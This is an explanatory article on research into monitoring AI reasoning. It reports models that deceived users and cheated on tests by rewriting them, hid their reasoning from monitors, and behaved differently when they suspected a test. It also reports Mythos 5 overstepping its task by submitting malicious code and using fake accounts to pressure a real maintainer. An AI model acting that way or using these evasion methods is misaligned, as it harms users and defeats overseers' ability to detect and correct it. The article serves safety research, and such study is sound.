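Besides using the impossible programming tasks described earlier, the researchers change the prompt and observe how the model's behavior changes. For example, they tell a model that its developer will not release it if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. If the model then answers more questions wrongly, the monitor should find the reason in its chain of thought. The researchers also use math problems that can be solved in only a few ways, each based on a known theorem. When the model gets the right answer, the monitor should find the theorem in its reasoning.

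The full collection contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. OpenAI has released the code for the score and some of the tests, but left out the tests that depend on private or restricted data.

Guan and colleagues also checked that the tests could detect obfuscation by training simple models with direct pressure on their reasoning. The tests detected the resulting damage, so a steady score is evidence against widespread obfuscation of the behaviors they cover. But OpenAI noted when it introduced the collection that each evaluation measures only one aspect of reasoning, and that many others remain untested.

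### OpenAI's evidence that it lost little

OpenAI argued that the accident probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. It first compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that could not. These scores agreed about as often as scores from two graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. Seeing the reasoning therefore seemed to affect scores no more than a small change in the instructions did.

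OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score over the affected parts of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. The company repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, to see what difference the exposure had made, and the score did not change. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. It says the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the risk of releasing these models. Before the investigation, the exposure could plausibly have had an effect large enough for any reasonable test to reveal, but the evidence makes this unlikely.

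However, the comparison between graders was not very precise. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of attempts. If seeing the reasoning changed the result in another 1%, that effect could easily go unnoticed among the other disagreements. OpenAI's comparison therefore puts an upper limit on how much the reasoning affected the scores, but it can't rule out a small effect.

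A weak influence could still matter in a long training run. Redwood assumes that such influences add up in proportion to the amount of training. Suppose the reasoning causes one ten-thousandth as much variation in the scores as all factors combined. A million episodes would then change the chain of thought about as much as 100 episodes in which the score depended entirely on the reasoning. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but says the companies that train the largest models probably know much more about it.

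In its post, OpenAI tried to address this concern with experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning. Various amounts of training did not produce the changes the researchers looked for, such as greater expressed confidence. All but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model. Redwood finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but a model might learn to leave out an occasional remark about its goals much sooner than it learns to sound more confident.

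### Rare disclosures that the score could miss

Redwood describes a case that would fit all of OpenAI's evidence. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking sometimes had an unintended goal of gaining power, and mentioned it in 0.1% of the affected episodes. Suppose also that the grader gave a lower score to the episodes that mentioned the goal and otherwise ignored the reasoning. The model would gradually learn not to mention the goal, but its reasoning would not change in any other important way.

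The penalty would have touched very few episodes:

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 in 100,000

Redwood's review misprints this product as 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. The correct figure weakens its case somewhat, but the number of affected episodes could still be large. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have used ten trillion tokens. If so, about 150 million tokens would have come from penalized episodes. At 10,000 tokens per episode, the model would have received a lower score for mentioning its goal in about 15,000 episodes. The true number could be smaller, because the 1.5% may refer only to the part of training in which the error occurred. OpenAI knows the scale of the training but treats it as a commercial secret.

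The monitorability score would hardly change if the model stopped mentioning worrying goals. In a large test with 10,000 true cases of misconduct, for example, the monitor might flag 9,000 and correctly pass 98% of innocent attempts. If ten of those flags depend on the model mentioning a worrying goal and the mentions disappear, the monitor flags 8,990 cases. The score then falls from 0.882 to 0.881, which is too little to notice among the random differences between test runs. If the tests never prompted the model to mention its goals, the score would not fall at all.

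OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this case unlikely but could not share why. They may have good reasons. If a model mentioned worrying goals in one of every 1,000 episodes, checking 3,000 randomly chosen episodes would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one mention. Redwood accepts that OpenAI may have checked enough episodes to rule out this particular problem, although there might be related remarks that nobody looked for.

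After training has finished, the absence of worrying goals from a model's chains of thought is much harder to interpret. The model may have no such goals, or it may no longer mention them. Expense claims pose the same problem, but there is no second measure of a model's goals as reliable as hotel records.

A stronger test would repeat the training without the exposure and count rare remarks in both versions of the model, as well as comparing their average scores. Researchers might find, for example, that the unexposed version mentioned a worrying goal in about ten of 10,000 chains of thought and the exposed version in none. But random differences between training runs could produce that gap too, so they might need several runs of each version, which would be expensive for a leading model. They would also have to find out whether the penalty had removed the goal or only the remarks about it.

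Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident caused the models to leave power-seeking goals or similarly worrying remarks out of their reasoning. Even then, it thinks a monitor would probably catch a model that tried to do something damaging, because the model would probably reveal the attempt in its reasoning. The main loss would be early warning, since developers might not learn that the model had bad goals until it acted on them, and might meanwhile use its output to train later models.

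Redwood's confidence also depends on how far it trusts OpenAI. If every unstated fact supports the company, Redwood thinks the post looks very reasonable. If readers set aside every claim made without evidence, as Redwood mostly did, the case is somewhat weaker. If the company chose its evidence to reassure people, Redwood finds the post "absolutely not convincing". Before publishing the post, OpenAI did add information that answered Redwood's most important questions.

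Redwood also warns against focusing too much on accidental grading. It thinks training on the output of earlier models, or spillover from penalties on a model's answers, could plausibly have affected monitorability more than the accident did. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, makes a similar argument about Anthropic. He suspects that its models write out considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He points out that Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself and don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers, which would make spillover more likely.

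### How easily Anthropic could have found the error

Redwood was more critical of Anthropic's failure to prevent repeated errors than of the likely damage to any one model. It argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the small leak in Opus 4.6. It speculates that many teams were building training tasks independently and that nobody was responsible for checking that the model's reasoning did not affect the score in any of those tasks.

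Redwood Research suggested inspecting exactly what the scoring programs received in 100 randomly chosen samples. If 8% of samples contained the reasoning, an inspector who knew what to look for would miss the problem only if none of the 100 contained it, which has a probability of 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. Redwood estimated that it should have taken a few hours of work to notice the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of weeks to set up a fairly reliable check for future models.

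This estimate now looks optimistic for Opus 4.6. If the error affected 0.2% of its episodes, as Anthropic estimated in August, a random sample of 100 episodes would miss it about 82% of the time. The same sample would miss an error affecting 0.01% of episodes about 99% of the time. Inspectors could do better by checking every type of training task instead of choosing episodes at random, because a single faulty program may score thousands of episodes.

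Redwood also proposed an automated check in which a program would alter the reasoning in a recorded attempt, leave everything else the same, and recalculate the score. If the score changes by more than it normally varies, the scoring program must be using the reasoning. One reader of the article remarked that software companies routinely run automated tests like this before releasing anything, and guessed that Anthropic's engineers and safety researchers had not been talking to each other.

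Redwood acknowledged that Anthropic's argument for the safety of Mythos Preview relied little on chain-of-thought monitoring, so protecting the reasoning was not one of the company's priorities. Anthropic had written that it had little confidence that any leading model would describe its reasoning completely and accurately. Redwood did not consider the errors typical of Anthropic's safety work and praised the company for disclosing them. But it worried that a similar error with a more capable model could be disastrous, and that such errors will become more likely as companies let AI models do more of the development.

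In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently not grading its models' reasoning. OpenAI later searched its training records and disclosed that it had done this by accident. Until then, even well-informed outsiders could not tell that it had made this mistake.

Anthropic had already conceded part of Redwood's criticism. In its April document, it said that the errors it found in training, monitoring and security posed no significant risk with Mythos Preview, but that the same rigor would not be enough for more capable models. With its new controls, Anthropic aims to reduce the share of episodes in which the scoring program can read the model's reasoning to less than 0.1%, according to a news report on Webull, a trading platform. In a training run of a billion episodes, that target would still allow almost a million such episodes.

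## Telling an AI model that it is being watched

In the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, any pressure on the models came from scores, whether or not the models knew that graders could read their reasoning. In other experiments, researchers tell a model in its prompt (the text it receives before it answers) that someone is reading its reasoning, but they give no reward or penalty. Any effect must then come from the notice itself and from what the model had already learned about being watched.

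### Misleading hints in exam questions

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 leading models in December 2025 with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, law and history. Each question came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints looked like a technical tag marking that answer as verified, and others were statements that a user who is usually right believed it. Mehta checked whether each model's reasoning mentioned the hint.

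The prompt had three versions. The first only asked the model to think step by step. The second added that its reasoning was being monitored and logged for research, and asked it to make sure the reasoning was accurate. The third told it to look for hints and report any it found.

| Prompt | Trials | Reasoning mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 1,908 | 20.7% |
| Notice of monitoring | 1,911 | 21.8% |
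| Direct request to report hints | 1,969 | 100% |

If the notice had no effect, a gap at least as large as the one between the first two rows would occur by chance 38% of the time (p = 0.38). If the trials are independent, the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 1.4 percentage points to a rise of about 3.8. A large average effect is therefore unlikely, even though the notice also asked for accuracy.

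The models differed enormously, as these seven show:

| Model | Trials with all three prompts | Mentioned without notice | Mentioned with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 600 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 548 | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 600 | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| Grok 4 | 590 | 21.4% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 578 | 32.3% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 600 | 48.5% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57 | 57.1% | 33.3% |

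With the notice, four of the 11 models mentioned hints more often and seven less often. Qwen's large drop is weak evidence because it comes from only about 19 trials per prompt. If Claude Opus 4's trials were split evenly, it mentioned the hint in 14 of 200 trials without the notice and 30 of 200 with it. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 100. One such result among 11 models could be luck, but GLM-4.7's rise was almost as unlikely to occur by chance. The notice may have made a few models more open without changing the average much.

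Mehta also tested stronger notices on some of the models, with 220 trials per notice. Models mentioned the hint in 33.2% of trials with the ordinary notice, 39.1% with a warning that hidden influences would be flagged, and 39.5% with all the wordings combined. Mehta recommends such warnings, but even the larger gap would arise by chance about one time in six if the wording made no difference. In another follow-up, models mentioned hints less often with the ordinary notice (45.9%) than without it (51.4%).

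### What the hint experiment could not show

To detect whether a model had mentioned the hint, a program searched for words and phrases such as "hint", "tag", "notice" and "I see that". It could count a stray phrase as a mention or miss a paraphrase, and nobody checked its results by hand.

This matters most for the direct request. When Mehta made the same request in 220 trials without a hint, the program recorded false reports in 68.2% of them. But if it used the same word list there, it would have counted a correct reply such as "I see no hints" as a false report. The 100% figure has the same weakness, since a model just told to look for hints will probably use the word. In a follow-up with seven kinds of hint, the reporting rate under the direct request was only 85% to 90%.

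The request also seems to have made models less accurate. In one follow-up, the share of correct answers fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the share of trials in which models chose the hinted answer rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Looking for the hint may have led models to give it more weight. However, Mehta did not match the questions across prompts, so some of the difference could come from harder questions.

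After each answer, Mehta asked the model if it had noticed a hint. Without the notice, models said yes in 99.4% of trials, and Mehta concludes that they had deliberately left the hint out. But a model can reread the question before replying, so a "yes" shows only that it can find the hint. The figures also conflict. In the trials without a direct request, models denied noticing a hint about 33 times, yet the results list 317 trials in which a model followed a hint, did not mention it and later denied it. Perhaps those models admitted seeing the hint but denied that it had influenced them.

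The experiment's main limitation is that the models usually had nothing incriminating to hide. In the 3,819 trials without a direct request, they chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint only 382 times, or 10%. When they didn't mention the hint, they had more often chosen a different answer. One model, for example, correctly explained what GDP stands for and ignored a tag that endorsed a wrong answer. The experiment shows that an ordinary notice does little to make models more forthcoming, but it hardly tests whether a model that is cheating would start to hide it.

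Models may also be less candid about cheating than about hints. The UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

### Small changes in style

A notice can affect how a model writes even if it discloses nothing more. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, had four copies of GPT-5.2 debate whether AI is conscious, in 100 sessions of ten rounds. They measured variety of vocabulary as the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so a 200-word message with 120 different words scores 0.6. Then they calculated how much this score rose between the first round and the last:

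| What the prompt told the debaters | Average rise in variety |
|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating them | 24.9% |
| Someone unspecified is monitoring and evaluating them | 24.2% |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating them | 22.2% |
| Nobody is monitoring them | 20.6% |
| Researchers are the audience but are not monitoring them | 17.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is larger than chance would readily explain. The gap between monitored and unmonitored debaters was not statistically significant, so the paper's title overstates its results. The gap between human and automated monitors was not significant either, though Covas and Hidalgo Toledo take it as partial evidence that models respond more strongly to people.

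They also report that the averages from a second run were within half a point of the first in each of four conditions. With 20 sessions per condition, chance alone should usually have produced gaps of about two points, so a match this close is a reason for caution.

The debaters took the same philosophical positions whatever the prompt, and their emotional tone did not change significantly. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo noticed more numbered lists and headings in the monitored debates. Tidier writing alone would not make misconduct harder for a monitor to detect.

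### Whether a model can control its reasoning

To hide something from a monitor, a model would need some control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a study of this ability, which researchers call controllability. The study paired problems from existing tests with instructions on how to write the chain of thought, such as writing only in lowercase or solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". A model's score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

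The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They understood the task, and often a model noted in its reasoning that it was breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026), the researchers' own summary of the study, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning but 61.9% in its answers.

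Telling models that they were being monitored or evaluated raised their scores by up to four percentage points. A rise from 3% to 7% would more than double a model's score, but the model would still fail more than nine times in ten.

Larger models generally had more control, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small open model, the score fell more than tenfold during training. OpenAI concludes that controllability is unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at present, but says nobody knows why it is so low or whether it will stay low.

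### Why following instructions is only a proxy

Chen and colleagues tested simple instructions, on the assumption that a model that cannot avoid one word is unlikely to be able to conceal a whole plan. Ideally, they would have tested whether models that already pursue harmful goals can keep those goals out of their reasoning, but current models seem to lack such goals. Even a model with a reason to misbehave might fail to hide that reason because it is unreliable or honestly reports itself.

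The argument works best for tasks in which the model has to write out its plan. When it doesn't have to, concealment may need no special control. GPT-5.2 left the hint out in 98% of Mehta's trials without being asked. Avoiding the word "chromosome" in a genetics problem is difficult because the model repeatedly needs the word to solve it, but a model can answer a question about GDP without mentioning a misleading tag.

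One reader of the summary suggested SHADE-Arena, with its secret side tasks, as a closer test. Another pointed out that newer Claude models scored lower than older ones and asked whether the newer models might be failing on purpose. Chen and colleagues thought it more likely that the newer models had received more reinforcement learning and that developers had put pressure on the reasoning of some older ones. They called both explanations hypotheses.

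A low score could also mean that the test did not bring out an ability the model has. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found evidence for this in how models begin their reasoning. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, almost always started with "Okay", even when the instructions ruled it out, for example by requiring capital letters. The instructions made an opening that followed them more likely, but its probability stayed below 0.25%.

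When the researchers kept these two models from using their stock openings, average compliance rose from 7.8% to 25.4% in Qwen and from 2.9% to 22.5% in OLMo. Also showing them an example raised it to 49.0% and 37.4%. A third model, GLM-5.2, averaged 50.0% without this help. The instructions and scoring differed from those in OpenAI's main results, so GLM's score is not directly comparable with the 15.4% maximum there. Even so, scores measured without this help understate what some models can do.

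Most of the gains came from instructions to add something to the reasoning or change its style. Instructions to leave something out, which are closer to hiding misconduct, gave more mixed results. Across the 12 models Van Deventer and colleagues compared, those better at leaving things out tended to be somewhat worse at adding or restyling, and were often harder to monitor. Models good at adding and restyling were mostly easier to monitor.

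An average over all the instructions can therefore mislead. Suppose one model follows 20% of instructions to add or restyle something and none to leave something out, while another follows none of the first kind and 20% of the second. If both kinds count equally, each model scores 10%, but only the second model gives its developer much reason to worry.

### More control and less disclosure

These comparisons between models cannot show whether gaining more control over its reasoning makes a model harder to monitor, because the models differ in many other ways. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a small open model to control its reasoning better and comparing it with the original. The training contained no examples of evading a monitor.

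Both versions then had to carry out a hidden side task alongside their main task while a monitor read their reasoning. On the monitorability score that OpenAI also used to check for damage from accidental grading, the original model averaged 0.94 and the more controllable one 0.68. With about 5% of innocent attempts wrongly flagged, the monitor caught nearly every side task the original model completed, but only roughly seven in ten of those the more controllable one completed. The score dropped to 0.68 without anyone asking the model to hide anything. When the researchers did ask, it fell to 0.22.

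Shorter reasoning explained part of the loss in some tests, but a gap remained between chains of thought of similar length. The model often completed the side task without mentioning it. The loss was much smaller when the side task needed written reasoning. On one set of science questions, the score was 0.07 lower than the original model's when the side task required a chain of thought, and 0.16 lower when the model could solve it without one. This fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between needing to write out reasoning and only tending to do so.

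Requests for openness recovered much of the loss. In some tests the more controllable model became as easy to monitor as the original, and in one it became easier. Because the score also counts false alarms, a model could not normally raise it by reporting hidden tasks everywhere. This is more encouraging than Mehta's result, but Yong and colleagues asked for specific information about side tasks and influences. A developer who doesn't know what a model might be hiding would have to ask a vaguer question.

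### Believing in a test and believing in a monitor

A model doesn't need a notice to conclude that someone is watching. It can infer this from the situation, or draw on documents about monitoring that it read in training. It can also conclude that the whole situation is a test, which is a different belief with different effects. ("Belief" is shorthand here for what a model's reasoning takes for granted.)

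| What the model believes | How this could affect its behavior |
|---|---|
| Someone is checking its actions or reasoning | It may behave better or hide more, both in tests and in real use |
| The people and systems around it are simulated | It may do things it would avoid if they were real, so a test overstates misconduct |
| The task is a test of its conduct | It may behave well only for the test, so the test understates misconduct |

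A model can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, it might think that a company's computers are real and monitored, or that it is in a simulation whose results nobody will read closely.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied how such reasoning develops in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given. They examined OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning to improve its abilities, before any safety training. In tests of its conduct, the share of attempts in which it mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never mentioned this in tests of its abilities, although other kinds of metagaming became more common there too.

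Some of this reasoning was about monitors rather than tests. In one scenario, the model was instructed not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that the people in charge would be able to see this, and decided to comply. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model like this would behave well only where it expects someone to look. If it believed a customer's privacy settings prevented logging, it might behave worse.

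More metagaming did not consistently make the model behave better, and in many of the scenarios the rate of misconduct stayed high or rose. When the model tried to work out what would earn a good score, it sometimes concluded that misconduct would. Telling a model that it is being evaluated could have the same unintended effect, because the model can't learn from the notice what the evaluator wants.

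In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming dropped from 54.9% of attempts at this stage of training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. The released model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may still reason about the test without writing that reasoning down. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish these two possibilities.

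Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations between its staff and its programming tool, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in sampled ChatGPT conversations. These figures count only cases in which a model wrote it down.

### Replaying an attack on a real person

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mistook a real person for part of a test. UK AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer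 to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". If it attacked because it thought they were simulated, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident without internet access, with a simulator responding to the model's actions.

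On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers stopped the original run just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, and let the model continue. The additions stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real. In separate copies, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

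After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person. But its attack rate did not fall, and it continued the attack in every replay even with all 16 additions. It usually stopped only when the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then it continued in three of 25 replays.

Asking the model would therefore have misled its overseers. In Mehta's experiment, models readily admitted seeing a hint, but here the model's correct answer to a question about harm did not predict its actions. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, the size of the gap between answers and actions depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

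The replays leave some room for doubt. The model may have noticed that the simulator's responses were artificial, although Järviniemi and colleagues think this did not affect their main findings about Mythos 5. The additions were also in a summary, where a model might give them less weight than it would give an instruction from the user.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favored the view that he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer was an AI. But a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file.

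This means a reasoning monitor can read a model's whole plan and still miss the misconduct, a problem that would not show up in a controllability score. A reader of Chen and colleagues' summary had worried that models might learn to write reasonable-sounding excuses instead of leaving out their plans. Chen and colleagues replied that this would probably take more effort than avoiding a word. Mythos 5 wrote such excuses without being told to, and there is no sign that it was trying to evade a monitor. Anthropic has said that in a similar incident of its own, its monitor would probably not have flagged the model, because the mistaken reasoning made the actions seem acceptable.

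### Newer models that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models through them to find out how common such attacks are. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did so in at most 1% of runs.

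The newer Anthropic models may really be better behaved, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a model attacks in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, it will attack in 18% of all runs. If its successor suspects a test in 90% of runs and is otherwise the same, it will attack in only 2% and look nine times safer, even though it is just as dangerous when it doesn't suspect a test.

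Counting only the runs in which the model's reasoning contains no such suspicion may not fully correct for this, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the task was for, it said 45% of the time that the task was at least partly a test of its conduct, far more often than its reasoning had suggested. The question may have prompted some of these answers.

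GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate, by contrast, may overstate how often it would attack real people, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence of misconduct, partly because Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated in July, when the target was a real person.

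## AI models that learn about their monitors from training documents

A notice in the prompt hardly changed how often models mentioned a misleading hint. But models can also learn about monitoring during pretraining, when developers first train them on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. That text can include research papers, companies' safety documents and blog posts about monitors that read chains of thought. A model may therefore know about its monitor from published accounts, as most Americans knew about the NSA's surveillance after June 2013.

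In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested how learning about its monitors from training documents affects a model that has something to hide. They used synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers further train an existing model on artificial documents that present a claim as fact, until the model treats it as true.

### Reading about the monitor

The researchers first trained each model on documents that led it to hide known product defects from users. They then made two copies of it. The control copy read more documents about this behavior. The other copy learned from its documents that a monitor flags signs of the behavior in a model's chain of thought and that detection leads to shutdown. Both copies read the same total number of documents, so the amount of extra training could not explain a difference between them. The documents contained no example chains of thought, and at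 this stage nobody rewarded or penalized the models for their reasoning.

In the test, the models handled customer support for products, about half of which had a defect. The researchers knew which products were defective, so as a second measure they could identify deceptive answers regardless of what the chain of thought contained.

They ran the experiment on eight models. In every one, the copy that had read about the monitor deceived users without being caught more often than the control did. The most detailed results are for gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download:

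| Share of responses | Control | Had read about the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive and detected | 44.7% | 12.0% |
| Deceptive and undetected | 1.7% | 25.7% |
| All deceptive responses | 46.4% | 37.7% |
| Visibility (detected share of deception) | 96% | 32% |

Total deception was only 19% lower in the copy trained on documents about the monitor, but detected deception was 73% lower because the monitor also caught a two-thirds smaller share of it. A developer who saw only the monitor's reports might conclude that the documents had prevented almost three-quarters of the deception.

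The formula from the expense-claim example shows how much each change contributed. If visibility had stayed at 96%, the monitor would have detected deception in about 36.3% of responses. The lower true rate therefore accounts for about 8 points of the 33-point drop in detected deception, and lower visibility accounts for the other 24 or so. If the calculation changes visibility first and the true rate second, the true rate accounts for only about 3 points.

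Even those few points may not reflect deterrence. In its second round, the control model was trained on more documents about hiding defects, which could have made it more deceptive and so widened the gap in total deception.

In conversations with customers who had a defective product, undetected deception rose from 3.1% to 50.9%, which was much worse than the overall result.

This result could have occurred because the model stopped using its chain of thought to work out what to tell the customer. To check, Haskins and colleagues turned the reasoning off. The control then deceived users in 10.5% of responses and the other copy in 16.6%. With reasoning on, the other copy's rate of undetected deception alone was 25.7%, so its chain of thought still seems to have helped it deceive, even when the monitor found nothing wrong.

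The researchers also had another AI model judge whether each chain of thought could plausibly have come from a conversation about a product without a defect. The judge ruled this out for 93.8% of the control's chains of thought but only 38.4% of those from the copy that knew about the monitor. A better monitor reading the same text might therefore not have caught much more, because most of that copy's chains of thought didn't reveal the defect.

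### Stealing credentials

In the second task, the model had to steal login credentials by writing a complete command that would send them out of the system. This took more working out than denying a defect as a support agent, so the model needed its written reasoning more.

Knowing about the monitor made less difference on the steps where gpt-oss-120b sent credentials out. The detection rate fell by 7.4% on those steps, compared with 22.5% on the others, where the model had often mentioned the theft without needing to. Yong and colleagues found the same pattern with their side tasks.

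Reassuringly, the monitor became only slightly worse at detecting the theft as it happened. But a developer would prefer to learn of the plan earlier, and detection fell more in the steps before the theft, where any advance warning would appear.

### Control over reasoning and faster cheating

After the eight models were trained on documents about the monitor, monitorability fell more in those with higher controllability. The correlation was 0.80 (p = 0.017), where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

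That figure is imprecise because it comes from only eight models, and a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.96. When Haskins and colleagues left out the three instructions about individual letters, such as writing in capitals, the correlation rose to 0.90, but eight models are too few to show that the improvement is real. More capable models might also be better at both things for some other reason. The training experiment by Yong and colleagues is better evidence that control itself matters, because they raised control in one model and its monitorability fell. They found a similar effect in Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, on tasks it carried out as an agent.

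Haskins and colleagues also studied what happens when a developer later penalizes a model's reasoning. They trained gpt-oss-120b with reinforcement learning on programming problems that it could cheat on by rewriting the tests. The model lost points whenever a monitor caught it reasoning about cheating. On average across five training runs, models that had read about the monitor learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster than the controls, although both had started at similar rates.

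The controls were trained with the same penalty, and OpenAI's experiment had already shown that a penalty alone can teach a model to hide its cheating. Knowing about the monitor seems to have helped the other models learn to hide it sooner. If models learn this much sooner, a developer who plans to stop training as soon as cheating becomes hard to see could have much less time to notice.

### What the experiment leaves open

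The models read far more about monitoring, and in far more concentrated form, than they would in ordinary pretraining. They had also learned to deceive users before they learned about the monitor. Haskins and colleagues therefore present the result as showing that models can start hiding their reasoning this way, not as evidence that today's models are likely to.

The documents also described both a monitor and the threat of a shutdown, which could have separate effects. Training a third copy on documents about a monitor whose reports have no consequences would help to separate the effect of knowing about the monitor from the effect of the threat.

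The threat may partly explain why the documents had a large effect when Mehta's notice in the prompt had almost none. The notice mentioned no punishment, and the models that received it mostly had nothing to hide. It was also much shorter than a collection of documents. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters.

It is also unclear what the models learned. They may have combined two facts, that a monitor looks for signs of deception and that detection leads to shutdown, and adjusted their reasoning accordingly. Or they may simply have learned from the documents to avoid a topic, without making that inference, a possibility Haskins and colleagues could not rule out. They also acknowledge that their monitor was probably simpler than the best ones in use, and that they had not tuned it for detection.

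A reader of the study suggested a more innocent explanation. The models had instructions not to confirm internal information to outsiders. A model that learns that somebody else reads its chain of thought might apply this rule to its reasoning as well as its answer, and leave the defect out of both without any goal of evading a monitor.

Examining the model's activations could help decide between these explanations. If the model still represents the defect internally and uses it to choose an answer, it is leaving that information out of the text. If not, it may have stopped using the information, and should do worse on tasks that require it. In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, probes could still detect misconduct that the chain of thought no longer showed, but a penalty had taught those models to obfuscate, so the result may not carry over to models that only read documents.

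The confidentiality explanation fits the customer support task well. It fits the credential theft task less well, because the model there was sending secrets to outsiders, though the effect was also smaller. The monitor loses the same visibility under either explanation, but the remedy could differ. If the model is applying a confidentiality rule too broadly, its developer might only have to make clear that the rule does not cover the company's own monitors. The reader asked whether the documents had addressed this.

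### Repairing a model that hides its reasoning

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, another team (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) followed the same procedure with gpt-oss-120b and tried to reverse its effect. Their version denied the defect in 55.6% of cases where there was one, and a monitor detected 39.5% of these denials. This detection rate was about as low as in the original experiment, which suggests that the first result was not a fluke of one training run.

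They then trained this model further, rewarding reasoning that helps to predict the model's own output. Some of the same researchers had earlier used this reward during training against a monitor. This time they did not reward the model for doing the task or use a monitor's verdict, so it had no particular monitor to learn to evade. They also concentrated the training on the least informative chains of thought, and penalized the model if the same reasoning began to lead to different outputs, which discourages it from developing a private code.

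| In cases with a defect | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model denied the defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Monitor detected the denial | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Undetected denials, as a share of all cases | about 34% | about 2% |
| Model disclosed the defect | 17.3% | 74.6% |

The repair both reduced the deception and made most of the remaining deception visible. Longer reasoning can't explain this, because its average length hardly changed. When Anwar and colleagues instead rewarded a copy of the model just for writing more, the copy refused to answer in 67.1% of cases, and the monitor still detected only 38.8% of its denials.

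Anwar and colleagues had caused the damage themselves, so they knew what to look for when they checked the repair. They say more work is needed to find out whether the improvement survives further training and whether it holds up when a model actively tries to evade its monitor.

### Teaching a model what earns a reward

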